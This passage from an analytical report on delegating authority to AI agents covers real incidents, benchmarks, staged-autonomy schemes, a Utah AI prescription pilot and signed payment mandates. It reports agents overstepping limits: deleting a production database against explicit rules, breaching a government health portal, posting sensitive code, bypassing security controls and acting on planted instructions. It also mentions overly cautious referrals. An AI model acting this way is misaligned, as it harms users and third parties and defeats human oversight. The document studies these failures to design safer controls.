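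The backups disappeared with it, and the newest other copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane published this account about 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone knew whether the data was recoverable. Railway did recover it, as Abdelwahab explains in the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster.

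Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones restricted to a single project and environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token on the website gave it more access than the work required. By either account, a user who followed the obvious steps ended up with far more access than necessary without knowing it.

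The missing delay probably mattered most. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay would have been enough. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rules. This "confession" received much of the attention, but it is weak evidence of what caused the action, because a model can compose a plausible explanation from the record in front of it. The confession is still useful for the rule the agent quoted, which banned destructive commands in Git, the program that tracks changes to code, unless the user requested them. The rule's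 purpose clearly covered deleting a storage volume, but the model had to infer this because the deletion wasn't a Git command.

### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's research team asked one of the company's agents to use the internet to research public spending on medicine. According to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, the agent tried several techniques to get the information and gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It opened both public and non-public files. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and by late September investigators had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information. They were still checking for wider damage, and Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three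 other government systems were potentially compromised.

Much of the government's complaint was about the delay. OpenAI found the breach in August while reviewing its models' misbehavior, and emailed a general government mailbox on September 10. Coker dates the breach to June, while AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives July 18, so the warning came between seven and fifteen weeks after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an urgent review and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offense.

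A list of approved websites might not have prevented this, because a public health statistics portal is an obvious place to look for health spending. It would have been better to limit what the agent could do on a site, allowing it to read published pages and download published files but not to probe for a way into the rest. Someone also needed to watch the agent while it ran, because a review in August was too late to stop a breach in June or July.

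Asking the user wouldn't have been enough either, because the researchers had no authority over the portal and so couldn't approve access to it. Agents that work on the open internet need an escalation rule that makes them stop at other people's access controls, whatever the user replies.

### Which incidents become public

In September 2026, OpenAI began using a new disclosure framework to publish cases of agents exceeding their authority, starting with the six covered in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). By mid-October the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose two new incidents it rated "critical" until months after they happened.

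OpenAI had been less open earlier in the year, when a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site. Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed the hijacking only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

The number of known incidents depends on who looks for them and who publishes what they find. A company that examines its agents' logs and reports 19 cases may have safer agents than one that reports none. Small failures are also less likely to become public than dramatic ones like those Lemkin, Yue and Crane described. Few people would post about an agent that had tidied the wrong folder.

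Public incidents are good evidence that a particular limit can fail. A single deletion was enough to show PocketOS that its token gave too much access, and other customers could check their own tokens the same day. But the incidents can't show how often agents overstep, because nobody knows whether five reported deletions, say, came from ten thousand similar tasks or ten million.

### Turning incidents into a test

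In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used incidents like these to build a test called AuthorizationBench. They searched social media, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers, and collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They turned each case into a task that an agent could carry out with simulated services, then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure to produce 286 tasks in total.

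Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions the user didn't authorize. In one, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account. In a recorded run, the agent posted sensitive code in a reply. It then reported the correct fix, so an ordinary test of ability would have counted the run as a success.

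The simulated services didn't block the forbidden actions, but the agent could always finish its task without them. It could message a simulated user, who answered questions and rejected any forbidden action it proposed but otherwise stayed silent. Zhang and colleagues ran all 286 tasks with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. A fifth model judged the results, and a person checked 100 of the runs and agreed with its judgment about unauthorized actions in 97.

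Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one setup of GLM 5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also varied by harness, from about 14% in two of them to 18.9% in the third.

| Comparison | Runs with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure or planted instruction | 23.5% or 17.6% |
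| Action would do direct harm or would not | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

More reasoning made no overall difference, but its effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. A company can't assume that paying for more reasoning will keep an agent within its instructions, and should test the model it uses.

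The comparison of pressures used 87 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version contained an attacker's text, such as a direct command or a forged approval, and the other contained a pressure that occurs in normal work. For example, the permitted method might take more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or an old instruction might still seem to apply. One of these ordinary pressures closely matches Yue's case, in which a lot of material pushes out an early detail that set the boundary.

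Ordinary pressures misled agents more than planted commands did, probably because developers train models to distrust such commands, whereas a convenient shortcut doesn't look like an attack. A company that tests its agents only against attackers would miss the failures caused by ordinary pressures. Attacks could still be at least as dangerous, because the benchmark's planted texts were fixed, while a real attacker can choose the most damaging action and keep rewriting the text until it works.

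Agents weren't clearly more careful when overstepping would leak data or lose money, since the gap between 17.9% and 20.8% is small enough to be chance. Models in *DelegationBench* usually responded to higher stakes, but they were only judging proposed actions.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, reasoning effort and harness. In 24% of these sets of three runs, at least one run went out of bounds. If every run had an independent 19% chance of a violation, the figure would be about 47%. The same agent therefore tends to overstep on the same tasks, so a company that finds such a task in testing can probably reproduce the failure and check whether a new limit fixes it.

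Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep on one. That holds only for tasks like these, each of which contains a temptation modeled on a known failure that most everyday requests don't contain. The tasks also ran for only about five minutes without access limits, and the judge looked only for the forbidden actions listed for each task. The 19.2% rate could be far too high for a typical office agent or too low for one that works unsupervised for days.

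### Whether asking prevents violations

The lower violation rate among agents that asked is only a correlation. The agents chose whether to ask, so whatever led some to ask may also have kept them within their authority. For example, a task with an obvious boundary, such as an unexpected payment, might prompt a question and also be easy to get right without one. Zhang and colleagues still found the association after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work, but tasks of the same type can differ in how obvious the boundary is.

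Another problem is that the study counted any question asked before the agent finished its task, even if the agent had already overstepped. The agent asked the user at least one question in 313 of the runs with a violation. In 214 of these (68%), every question came after the first unauthorized action.

Counting only questions that came before any violation would make the comparison unfair. An agent that oversteps at its second step has had almost no chance to ask first, so the earliest violations would all count against the agents that didn't ask. Asking would then look much better, with 99 violations in 2,034 runs, or about 5%.

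An experiment could settle the matter by giving the same agents the same tasks and requiring them to ask for approval in a random half of the runs. The benefit of asking might still be smaller in practice, because the simulated user had instructions to refuse every forbidden proposal, whereas most testers in Anthropic's study approved the dangerous command.

### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied how agents disappoint their users. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. They read 120 posts that described failures, drafted a list of categories, and then used a model to search larger samples for categories they had missed. The final list has 23 categories in seven groups. It covers how an agent carried out delegated work and leaves out service outages and tasks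 that were too hard.

A model then sorted the whole collection and found 6,623 descriptions of failures in 4,367 posts. One of the seven groups concerns the limits of an agent's authority.

| Complaint | Descriptions | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 88 | 1.3% |
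| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |
| Acted outside its assigned role | 52 | 0.8% |
| Gave other agents too much work or access | 42 | 0.6% |

One user, for example, wanted an agent only to recommend changes to a document, but it started rewriting sections. Other failures were more common. Agents kept running without making progress in 1,017 descriptions, the largest category, and ignored an explicit instruction in 863 complaints.

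In the Reddit posts, complaints about agents failing to ask were more than three times as common as complaints about needless questions. People are more likely to post about a deleted file than about an extra click, so these counts can't show which mistake agents make more often, and the researchers don't use them for that. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, participants rated needless asking among the least serious failures, at 1.9 out of 5. The counts are therefore compatible with *SteerBench-Work*, where needless holding back was the much more common mistake.

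The survey supports this caution. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the categories and reported whether they had experienced anything similar. How often a category appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it. Before seeing the scenarios, only half the participants could recall a specific failure. Thirteen of 16 had used an agent that flattered them too much, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

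People also can't report failures they don't notice. Participants expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to spot, including bypassed security controls and consequential actions taken without asking. The sorting model also missed roughly a third of the failures that human readers found in a sample of posts.

When participants were also asked what they would change after a failure, the most common answer, at 36%, was to give the agent better instructions. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest tighter permissions than those who had experienced one, who relied more on instructions and checking by hand. Better instructions help when the original request was vague, but Lemkin and Yue had both given clear orders. An agent with narrower access could not have carried out the deletions.

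Five of the survey's 17 participants had seen an agent bypass a security control. With so few people, the true share among similar users could be anywhere from about 13% to 53%. The survey comes closer than Reddit to measuring how common a failure is, but it counts people rather than tasks, so someone who has seen a bypass once in a thousand tasks counts the same as someone who sees one every week.

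To measure how often its own agents exceed their authority, a company would have to select sessions at random before knowing how they turned out, then compare each agent's actions with what the user had allowed. If reviewers found unauthorized actions in three of 500 such sessions, the measured rate would be 0.6%. The true rate would probably be between 0.2% and 1.7%, provided the reviewers noticed every violation.

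## Raising and lowering authority as a record builds up

A company that has measured how often its agent makes mistakes can use that rate to decide whether to give the agent more or less discretion. Hospitals do this with trainee doctors, who begin under close supervision and eventually work alone.

### How hospitals entrust trainees

In 2005, the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed making this decision separately for each task. An entrustable professional activity is a piece of clinical work, such as admitting a patient or performing a lumbar puncture, that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee is competent at it. The trainee has a supervision level for each activity:

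1. Watch only.
2. Do the work with a supervisor in the room.
3. Do it with a supervisor quickly available.
4. Do it unsupervised.
5. Supervise others.

A resident might admit patients alone but still need a supervisor in the room for a lumbar puncture.

Supervisors often disagree about who is ready. In *A Reliability Analysis of Entrustment-Derived Workplace-Based Assessments* (2020), Kelleher, Kinnear and colleagues studied more than 166,000 ratings of internal medicine residents at one American hospital. At a given stage of training, differences between raters explained 37% of the variation in scores, while differences between residents explained only 19%. A typical month's ratings had a reliability of about 0.40, on a scale where 1 means scores reflect only real differences between residents. Over 36 months, reliability rose to 0.63.

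The question assessors are asked also affects how reliable their scores are. In *Can I leave the theatre?* (2014), Weller and colleagues analyzed 338 assessments of anesthesia trainees. Scores based on how closely a trainee needed to be supervised were much more reliable than conventional scores. A company could similarly ask several reviewers whether they would have let an agent's work go out without checking it, instead of asking one reviewer to rate it out of ten.

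### A level for each of an agent's skills

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a similar system for AI agents. Like Feng and colleagues' scale, it defines levels partly by what the person does, but it adds rules for moving between them.

| Level | What the agent may do with this skill | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observe, without producing anything | Guides what it learns |
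| L0 | Write drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft |
| L1 | Produce work intended for use | Approves each output before it has outside effects |
| L2 | Do the work alone, under monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

A person can move a skill from Pre-L0 to L0 after a period of observation. For later promotions, the system divides the agent's outputs into equal batches (of 50, for example) and calculates the share that a person had to correct. The latest share must be below a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the company has a validated program for scoring quality, enough outputs must also pass its check. Even then, the skill moves up only when a person authorizes the promotion and the system records it.

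The system automatically lowers a skill's level when corrections exceed a limit or when the agent's cases become too unfamiliar. To regain the level, the agent must meet the conditions again and a person must reauthorize it. Requiring a person's approval to raise the level but not to lower it makes sense when a mistaken demotion adds some review time and a mistaken promotion could let an agent harm a customer.

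Requiring improvement is a poor test, though. An agent that has needed no corrections for four batches can't improve, so under the published formula it could never be promoted. With batches of 50, an agent whose underlying correction rate stays at 4% would appear to improve about 40% of the time by chance. A company would do better to require a low correction rate over a long record.

A more serious weakness, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, is that corrections also become rare when the reviewer stops reading carefully. If an agent gets 10% of its work wrong and its reviewer catches 13.6% of the errors, the rate from Anthropic's tester study, the correction rate would be only 1.4%. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice them. If a reviewer misses most of the planted errors, the company should disregard that reviewer's approvals when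 deciding whether to promote the agent.

Nobody has yet shown that these rules promote the right skills. The pilot tested only how the system measures and restores quality, with 40 to 60 prompts in each comparison and one model grading another's answers. Its results suggest that a single average is a poor trigger for demotion. When requests moved to a new topic, the average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step was 0.770.

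### Adjusting authority by degrees

Dixon's Bayesian policy moves authority in smaller steps, by changing the weight of an AI's recommendation relative to an established process. For example, if the AI suggests ordering 1,000 units and the usual method suggests 600, a weight of 25% gives an order of 700. The policy assumes the organization can't observe the AI's current reliability directly, so it updates an estimate as results arrive, then picks a weight that accounts for the risk and for later decisions.

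Unlike Weber and Taneja's system, the policy can raise authority without a person approving each increase. That is reasonable when the weight goes from 25% to 30%, but less so when an agent gains the power to act alone. The policy also requires the organization to keep running its usual method. This costs money, but the organization always has something to compare the AI with and a process to fall back on.

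The weights don't work for yes-or-no actions, but a company can still move an approval threshold gradually. A shop could raise its agent's refund limit from $100 to $130 after a good quarter and lower it to $80 after a bad one, and require a manager to approve any increase.

### What a clean record can show

If an agent with a true error rate of p handles n independent cases, the chance that it makes no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A higher error rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so after n cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

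With 250 clean cases, the upper bound on an agent's error rate is 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but it could also be close to it, so an agent with 250 clean cases could still make about 120 errors in its next 10,000 cases.

These figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share q, the bound becomes about 3/(nq).

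| Cases with no error found | Reviewers catch all errors | They catch half | They catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 8.8% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

With the weakest reviewers, showing an error rate below 0.1% would take about 22,000 cases.

The formula also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. If an agent has processed 250 refunds for kettles and coats, its record is weak evidence of how well it will handle refunds for canceled flights. Repeated cases also add less evidence than new ones. If 50 customers each make much the same request five times, the record contains 250 refunds but may provide little more evidence than 50 would.

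Most records are too short to show whether an agent will cause a rare disaster. If one action in 10,000 destroys a database, an agent has a 97.5% chance of completing 250 actions without destroying one. Ruling out even that rate would take about 30,000 actions without such a loss. To guard against this kind of harm, the company should restrict what the agent can access, whatever its record.

A company can also overestimate an agent's reliability by restarting the count after every error. An agent with a 1.2% error rate has only about a 5% chance of handling its first 250 cases without an error. But if the company keeps waiting for 250 error-free cases in a row, the agent will get there after about 1,600 cases on average. The company should count the errors instead. With one error in 250 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.9%, and it takes about 400 cases with only one error to bring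 it back to 1.2%.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In medicine, Utah has tried giving AI authority in stages. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions there, under an agreement that waives certain state rules. The signed agreement, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), sets out three phases.

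| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if the drug is on an approved list. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the list at 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may not start a drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

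A patient first proves their identity and photographs the bottle or label. The system checks a prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. A case goes to a doctor if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the case falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information or raises safety concerns. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a doctor.

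Utah's agreement on AI prescriptions requires doctors to review prescriptions for 250 patients in total. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) repeated a report that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much stronger test. If the 250 patients were spread evenly over the 192 drugs, each drug would have about 1.3. Even ten cases without an error for one drug would be compatible with an error rate of 26%.

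The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score the system must reach. Taken literally, the phase depends only on the patient count. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, so it could stop the system from advancing to the next phase, but a doctor or patient couldn't tell from the document what result would lead the state to do so.

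### What the pilot has found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI did not approve the other 28% of requests. Doctors agreed with 69% of its clinical referrals and called the other 31% overly cautious.

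The 97% figure favors the AI because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so an error the first doctor approved would have counted as a success. Both doctors also relied on the information the AI had collected, and might not have noticed if it had missed a question it should have asked. The doctors worked for Doctronic, which benefits if the pilot advances. The state has begun an independent review.

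The published summary doesn't give the number of cases. If the AI had recommended 180 renewals, which is 72% of 250, the remaining 3% would be about five cases, and the true share could be from about 1% to 6%. These are disagreements, not proven errors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks.

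After about three months, the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system, but the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, most of which it plans to measure in later phases. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months.

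Doctors' organizations have objected. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only afterward, and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. According to News From The States, officials also said they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, but the agreement doesn't specify what counts as missing them. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

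The American College of Physicians argues that a renewal is often less routine than it looks, because the request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. That objection is strongest for the later phases. A doctor who reviews a renewal a week later can correct the prescription, but the patient has already missed a chance for an earlier examination. In May, the state considered requiring access to patients' existing health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The slides for the medical board list better requirements for records among the pilot's improvements.

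Utah has extended the approach to first-time prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an acne treatment program by the company Nolla Health, also with three stages of review by doctors. A good record on renewals is weak support for this extension, because someone renewing a prescription already has a diagnosis from a clinician and has usually taken the drug before.

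### When the model, prompt or tools change

An agent's behavior can change suddenly when its developer replaces the model or someone edits its instructions, whereas a doctor who moves to another hospital keeps most of their skill. In the AuthorizationBench tests, even changing the harness affected how often GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authority.

Doctronic's pilot shows how a smaller change can undermine a record. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, since doctors had found some referrals overly cautious. If the 31% applies to all the requests the AI didn't approve, up to about one in nine of the tuned system's approvals would be for requests of a kind it used to refer to a doctor. The 91% agreement rate comes from the more cautious version, so it doesn't cover those cases. Under the pilot agreement, the phases don't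 restart when Doctronic changes the system.

A company can apply part of an agent's old record to a new version by running the new version on past cases. If the new version decides 240 of 250 cases the same way, reviewers can concentrate on the other ten. But this tests the agent's decisions better than how it gathers information. If the old version always asked whether the patient was pregnant and the new one doesn't, the old conversations still contain the answer, so the new version could decide correctly in the test but miss a real patient's pregnancy.

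The company could then count part of the agent's record with the old version. For example, it might treat 250 clean cases as 50 and require 200 new ones before restoring the agent's full discretion. How much to count is a judgment, but choosing a number explicitly is better than assuming that the record carries over completely or not at all.

A new model affects every skill an agent has, so all of them need retesting. A new tool may need a narrower response. If a refund agent gains the ability to issue store credit, the company can require approval for store credit and keep its existing rules for refunds, once it has checked that the new tool hasn't changed how the agent handles them.

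### What should trigger a demotion

A rule for lowering an agent's authority has to distinguish a real decline from bad luck. Suppose reviewers check every output, and the company lowers the agent's authority for a skill when three or more outputs in a batch of 50 need correction. An agent with a 1% error rate would reach that threshold by chance in about 1.4% of batches. If its error rate rose to 5%, it would have a 46% chance of reaching the threshold in each batch, so the company would typically notice within two or three batches.

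That works while people see every output. Under Weber and Taneja's system, a person intervenes only in exceptional cases once a skill reaches L2, so corrections could fall because nobody is checking the outputs. The company needs to keep reviewing a random sample to know whether performance has declined. In Utah's third phase, a system that renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month might have as few as 50 of them reviewed. If its error rate were 2%, a sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of containing no errors.

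Some events should lower an agent's authority immediately, without waiting for an error rate. An agent that uses a credential it found by chance or acts after a refusal has shown that a limit failed, even if its previous thousand actions were fine. A change of model or a run of unfamiliar cases should also lower its authority until someone has tested the agent under the new conditions. In the prescription pilot, a rise in referrals from pharmacists would be another useful trigger, because pharmacists see each renewal before the patient takes the drug, while a doctor might not see the monthly sample until weeks later.

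## Authority in software, purchasing, customer service and research

An agent's good record justifies giving it more authority only if someone can tell whether each piece of work was right. Running tests on a program may take seconds, while an expert may need days to check a scientific conclusion. Kinds of work also differ in whether anyone can undo a mistake and in who is harmed by it. The same error rate may therefore justify wide discretion in one job and very little in another.

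| Work | Checking a result | Undoing an action | Who bears a mistake | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software before release | Cheap, with tests and line-by-line comparison | Easy | The developer, in lost time | Agent edits and tests freely |
| Software in live use | Harder, since faults may appear late | Code is easy to restore, data often isn't | Customers and the company | Approval for each change |
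| Purchasing | Cheap for price and seller, harder for suitability | Depends on the seller's terms | Usually the buyer | Spending cap and approved sellers |
| Customer service | Cheap for refunds, harder for promises | Money is hard to get back | The company or the customer | Refund cap, then a manager |
| Research | Often needs an expert | Easy for a draft, hard once people rely on it | Whoever acts on the result | Free exploration, reviewed conclusions |

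### What people use agents for

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the service that other companies use to build products on Claude, and on data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. For privacy reasons the researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data, so Claude classified it and rated each sampled call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy.

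Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. Counting calls exaggerates software's share, because a coding agent may edit files two hundred times in one task while a shopping agent pays once.

Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would take about four irreversible actions. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, but the true share is probably lower because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

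The risk ratings are also rough. The group of calls in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, although money lost on a bad trade can't be recovered. Anthropic couldn't tell whether those trades were real, and it expects many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

### Software before and after release

A coding agent can work on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main code unchanged. Version control saves each set of changes, so a developer can compare two versions line by line and restore the earlier one. The agent can also run the project's tests, see which ones fail and try again. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the main code. Another developer reads the changes, and the team can block the merge until the tests pass and that developer approves. The team then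 releases the code to customers.

Before a change is merged, a mistake wastes some time and computing, and the developer can delete the branch. A company can therefore let the agent edit, test and retry without asking, as long as the agent can't reach live systems from where it works. The reviewer then makes one decision about the finished work instead of approving each command. That review is far from perfect. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed only 39% of hidden defects, so this freedom is safest where the tests are thorough.

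After release, restoring the old code stops a fault but doesn't undo what the fault has already done. If a billing error charges 3,000 customers twice, a developer may restore the old code in ten minutes, but the company still has to refund the customers, and some may have overdrawn their accounts. Permission tiers, like those in the Kubernetes design, therefore become stricter as an agent gets closer to production.

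*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers who divide their work this way. Kai Zhou of the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all of his own coding. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests that he could still reject in the morning. But when Claude reviews someone else's pull request for him, he checks each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman of Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, checks every tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

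Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting its own product, so their accounts are weak evidence of how well the arrangement works. They do suggest that experienced engineers want to keep control of live systems and anything another person will read.

### How experience changes supervision

The February study also measured how Claude Code's users supervise it. People who had run fewer than 50 sessions turned off manual approval completely in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

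Anthropic's explanation is that new users have little reason to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but more interruptions aren't evidence that experienced users catch dangerous actions. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A user who notices the agent heading in the wrong direction may still miss a single destructive command, as most testers did in Anthropic's later experiment. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

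Claude also limited its own discretion by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval before an action. In 35% it offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked for clarification of a vague request, and in 12% it asked for a password or other access. An agent that stops often may therefore be asking mostly for facts and preferences, so a company that wants it to ask for permission should count requests for permission separately.

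These figures come from a period when Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Since auto mode became the default, Claude has worked nine times as long between interruptions, according to Vorwerck. People are also gaining experience quickly. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and found that average use was 20 hours a week. One engineer at Gusto ran 2,425 sessions between December and early August. At that pace, a new user would reach 750 sessions in under three months.

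### Signed permission to spend

Software can check a purchase's price and seller exactly, but not whether the buyer will be happy with it. Undoing the purchase depends on the seller, who may take back a pair of shoes but not a non-refundable ticket. The buyer usually bears the loss unless they can show that they never authorized the payment. Current payment systems for agents are therefore designed mainly to record exactly what the buyer allowed.

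AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers the money. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a companion standard for online shopping, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

If the buyer is present, they see the final basket and sign both mandates. Otherwise, they sign "open" mandates in advance that set limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular purchase within those limits. For example, a runner could sign open mandates for trail shoes that are out of stock, and the agent would sign closed mandates to buy a pair when one becomes available.

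1. The agent drafts open mandates for one pair in size 9, costing no more than $120, from any of three named shops, before Friday. The runner reads and signs them on a trusted screen, which must run on ordinary program code rather than an AI model.
2. On Wednesday the agent finds a pair for $110. The shop sends a signed record of the basket, and the agent signs closed mandates tied to it by a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if any detail of the basket changes.
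3. The company that holds the runner's card details checks the payment mandate against the limits. If it passes, the company releases a payment credential to the agent.
4. The shop checks the checkout mandate and asks its payment processor to take the money. The processor confirms that the credential is for this purchase.
5. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

If an attacker uses a web page to trick the agent into trying to buy a $900 watch, the payment fails because the runner never signed for it. Both the shop and the card company must run their checks in ordinary code, even if they also use AI models to communicate, so that the attacker can't use persuasive text to change the result.

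AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a buyer can set, including a range for each payment amount, a total budget, the permitted sellers and payment methods, and conditions for reusing the mandate. The protocol also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent has had enough time to finish. An office could sign an open mandate for up to $60 of printer paper a month and still have someone approve every laptop purchase.

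A manager who caps payments to each supplier might not expect that adding suppliers raises the total an agent can spend. An agent that may pay each of five suppliers up to $200 a week can spend $1,000 a week. Adding five more suppliers doubles that to $2,000, even if no cap changes. The payment company Dakota deals with this by requiring an overall ceiling, on either the total amount or the number of payments, before a user can add a payee. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget.

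The agent drafts the mandate, so a buyer who signs without reading it can authorize far more than they meant to. AP2 doesn't cover how the agent works out what the buyer wants. It also relies on the agent not to present a second open mandate until the previous one has been rejected, even though the protocol elsewhere treats the agent as a possible attacker. A card company that wants a firm limit should therefore keep its own count of what the agent has spent.

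The signed records can show what the buyer allowed and what the shop offered, but AP2 leaves the rules for settling disputes to others. If the runner has wide feet and the agent buys a narrow pair, the records will show that everyone followed the mandate, so the runner will have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

The rules may still change. Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, as a starting point for a shared standard. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the group's announcement to April 28, 2026.

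### Refunds and promises

A shop can check a refund against its own records, which makes an amount limit practical. But the refund rule described earlier limits only the amount per order, to $100, so an agent that handles 2,000 orders a day could still pay out $200,000 a day. If refunds normally total about $6,000 a day, a daily ceiling of $10,000 would stop a faulty agent early and rarely affect ordinary business.

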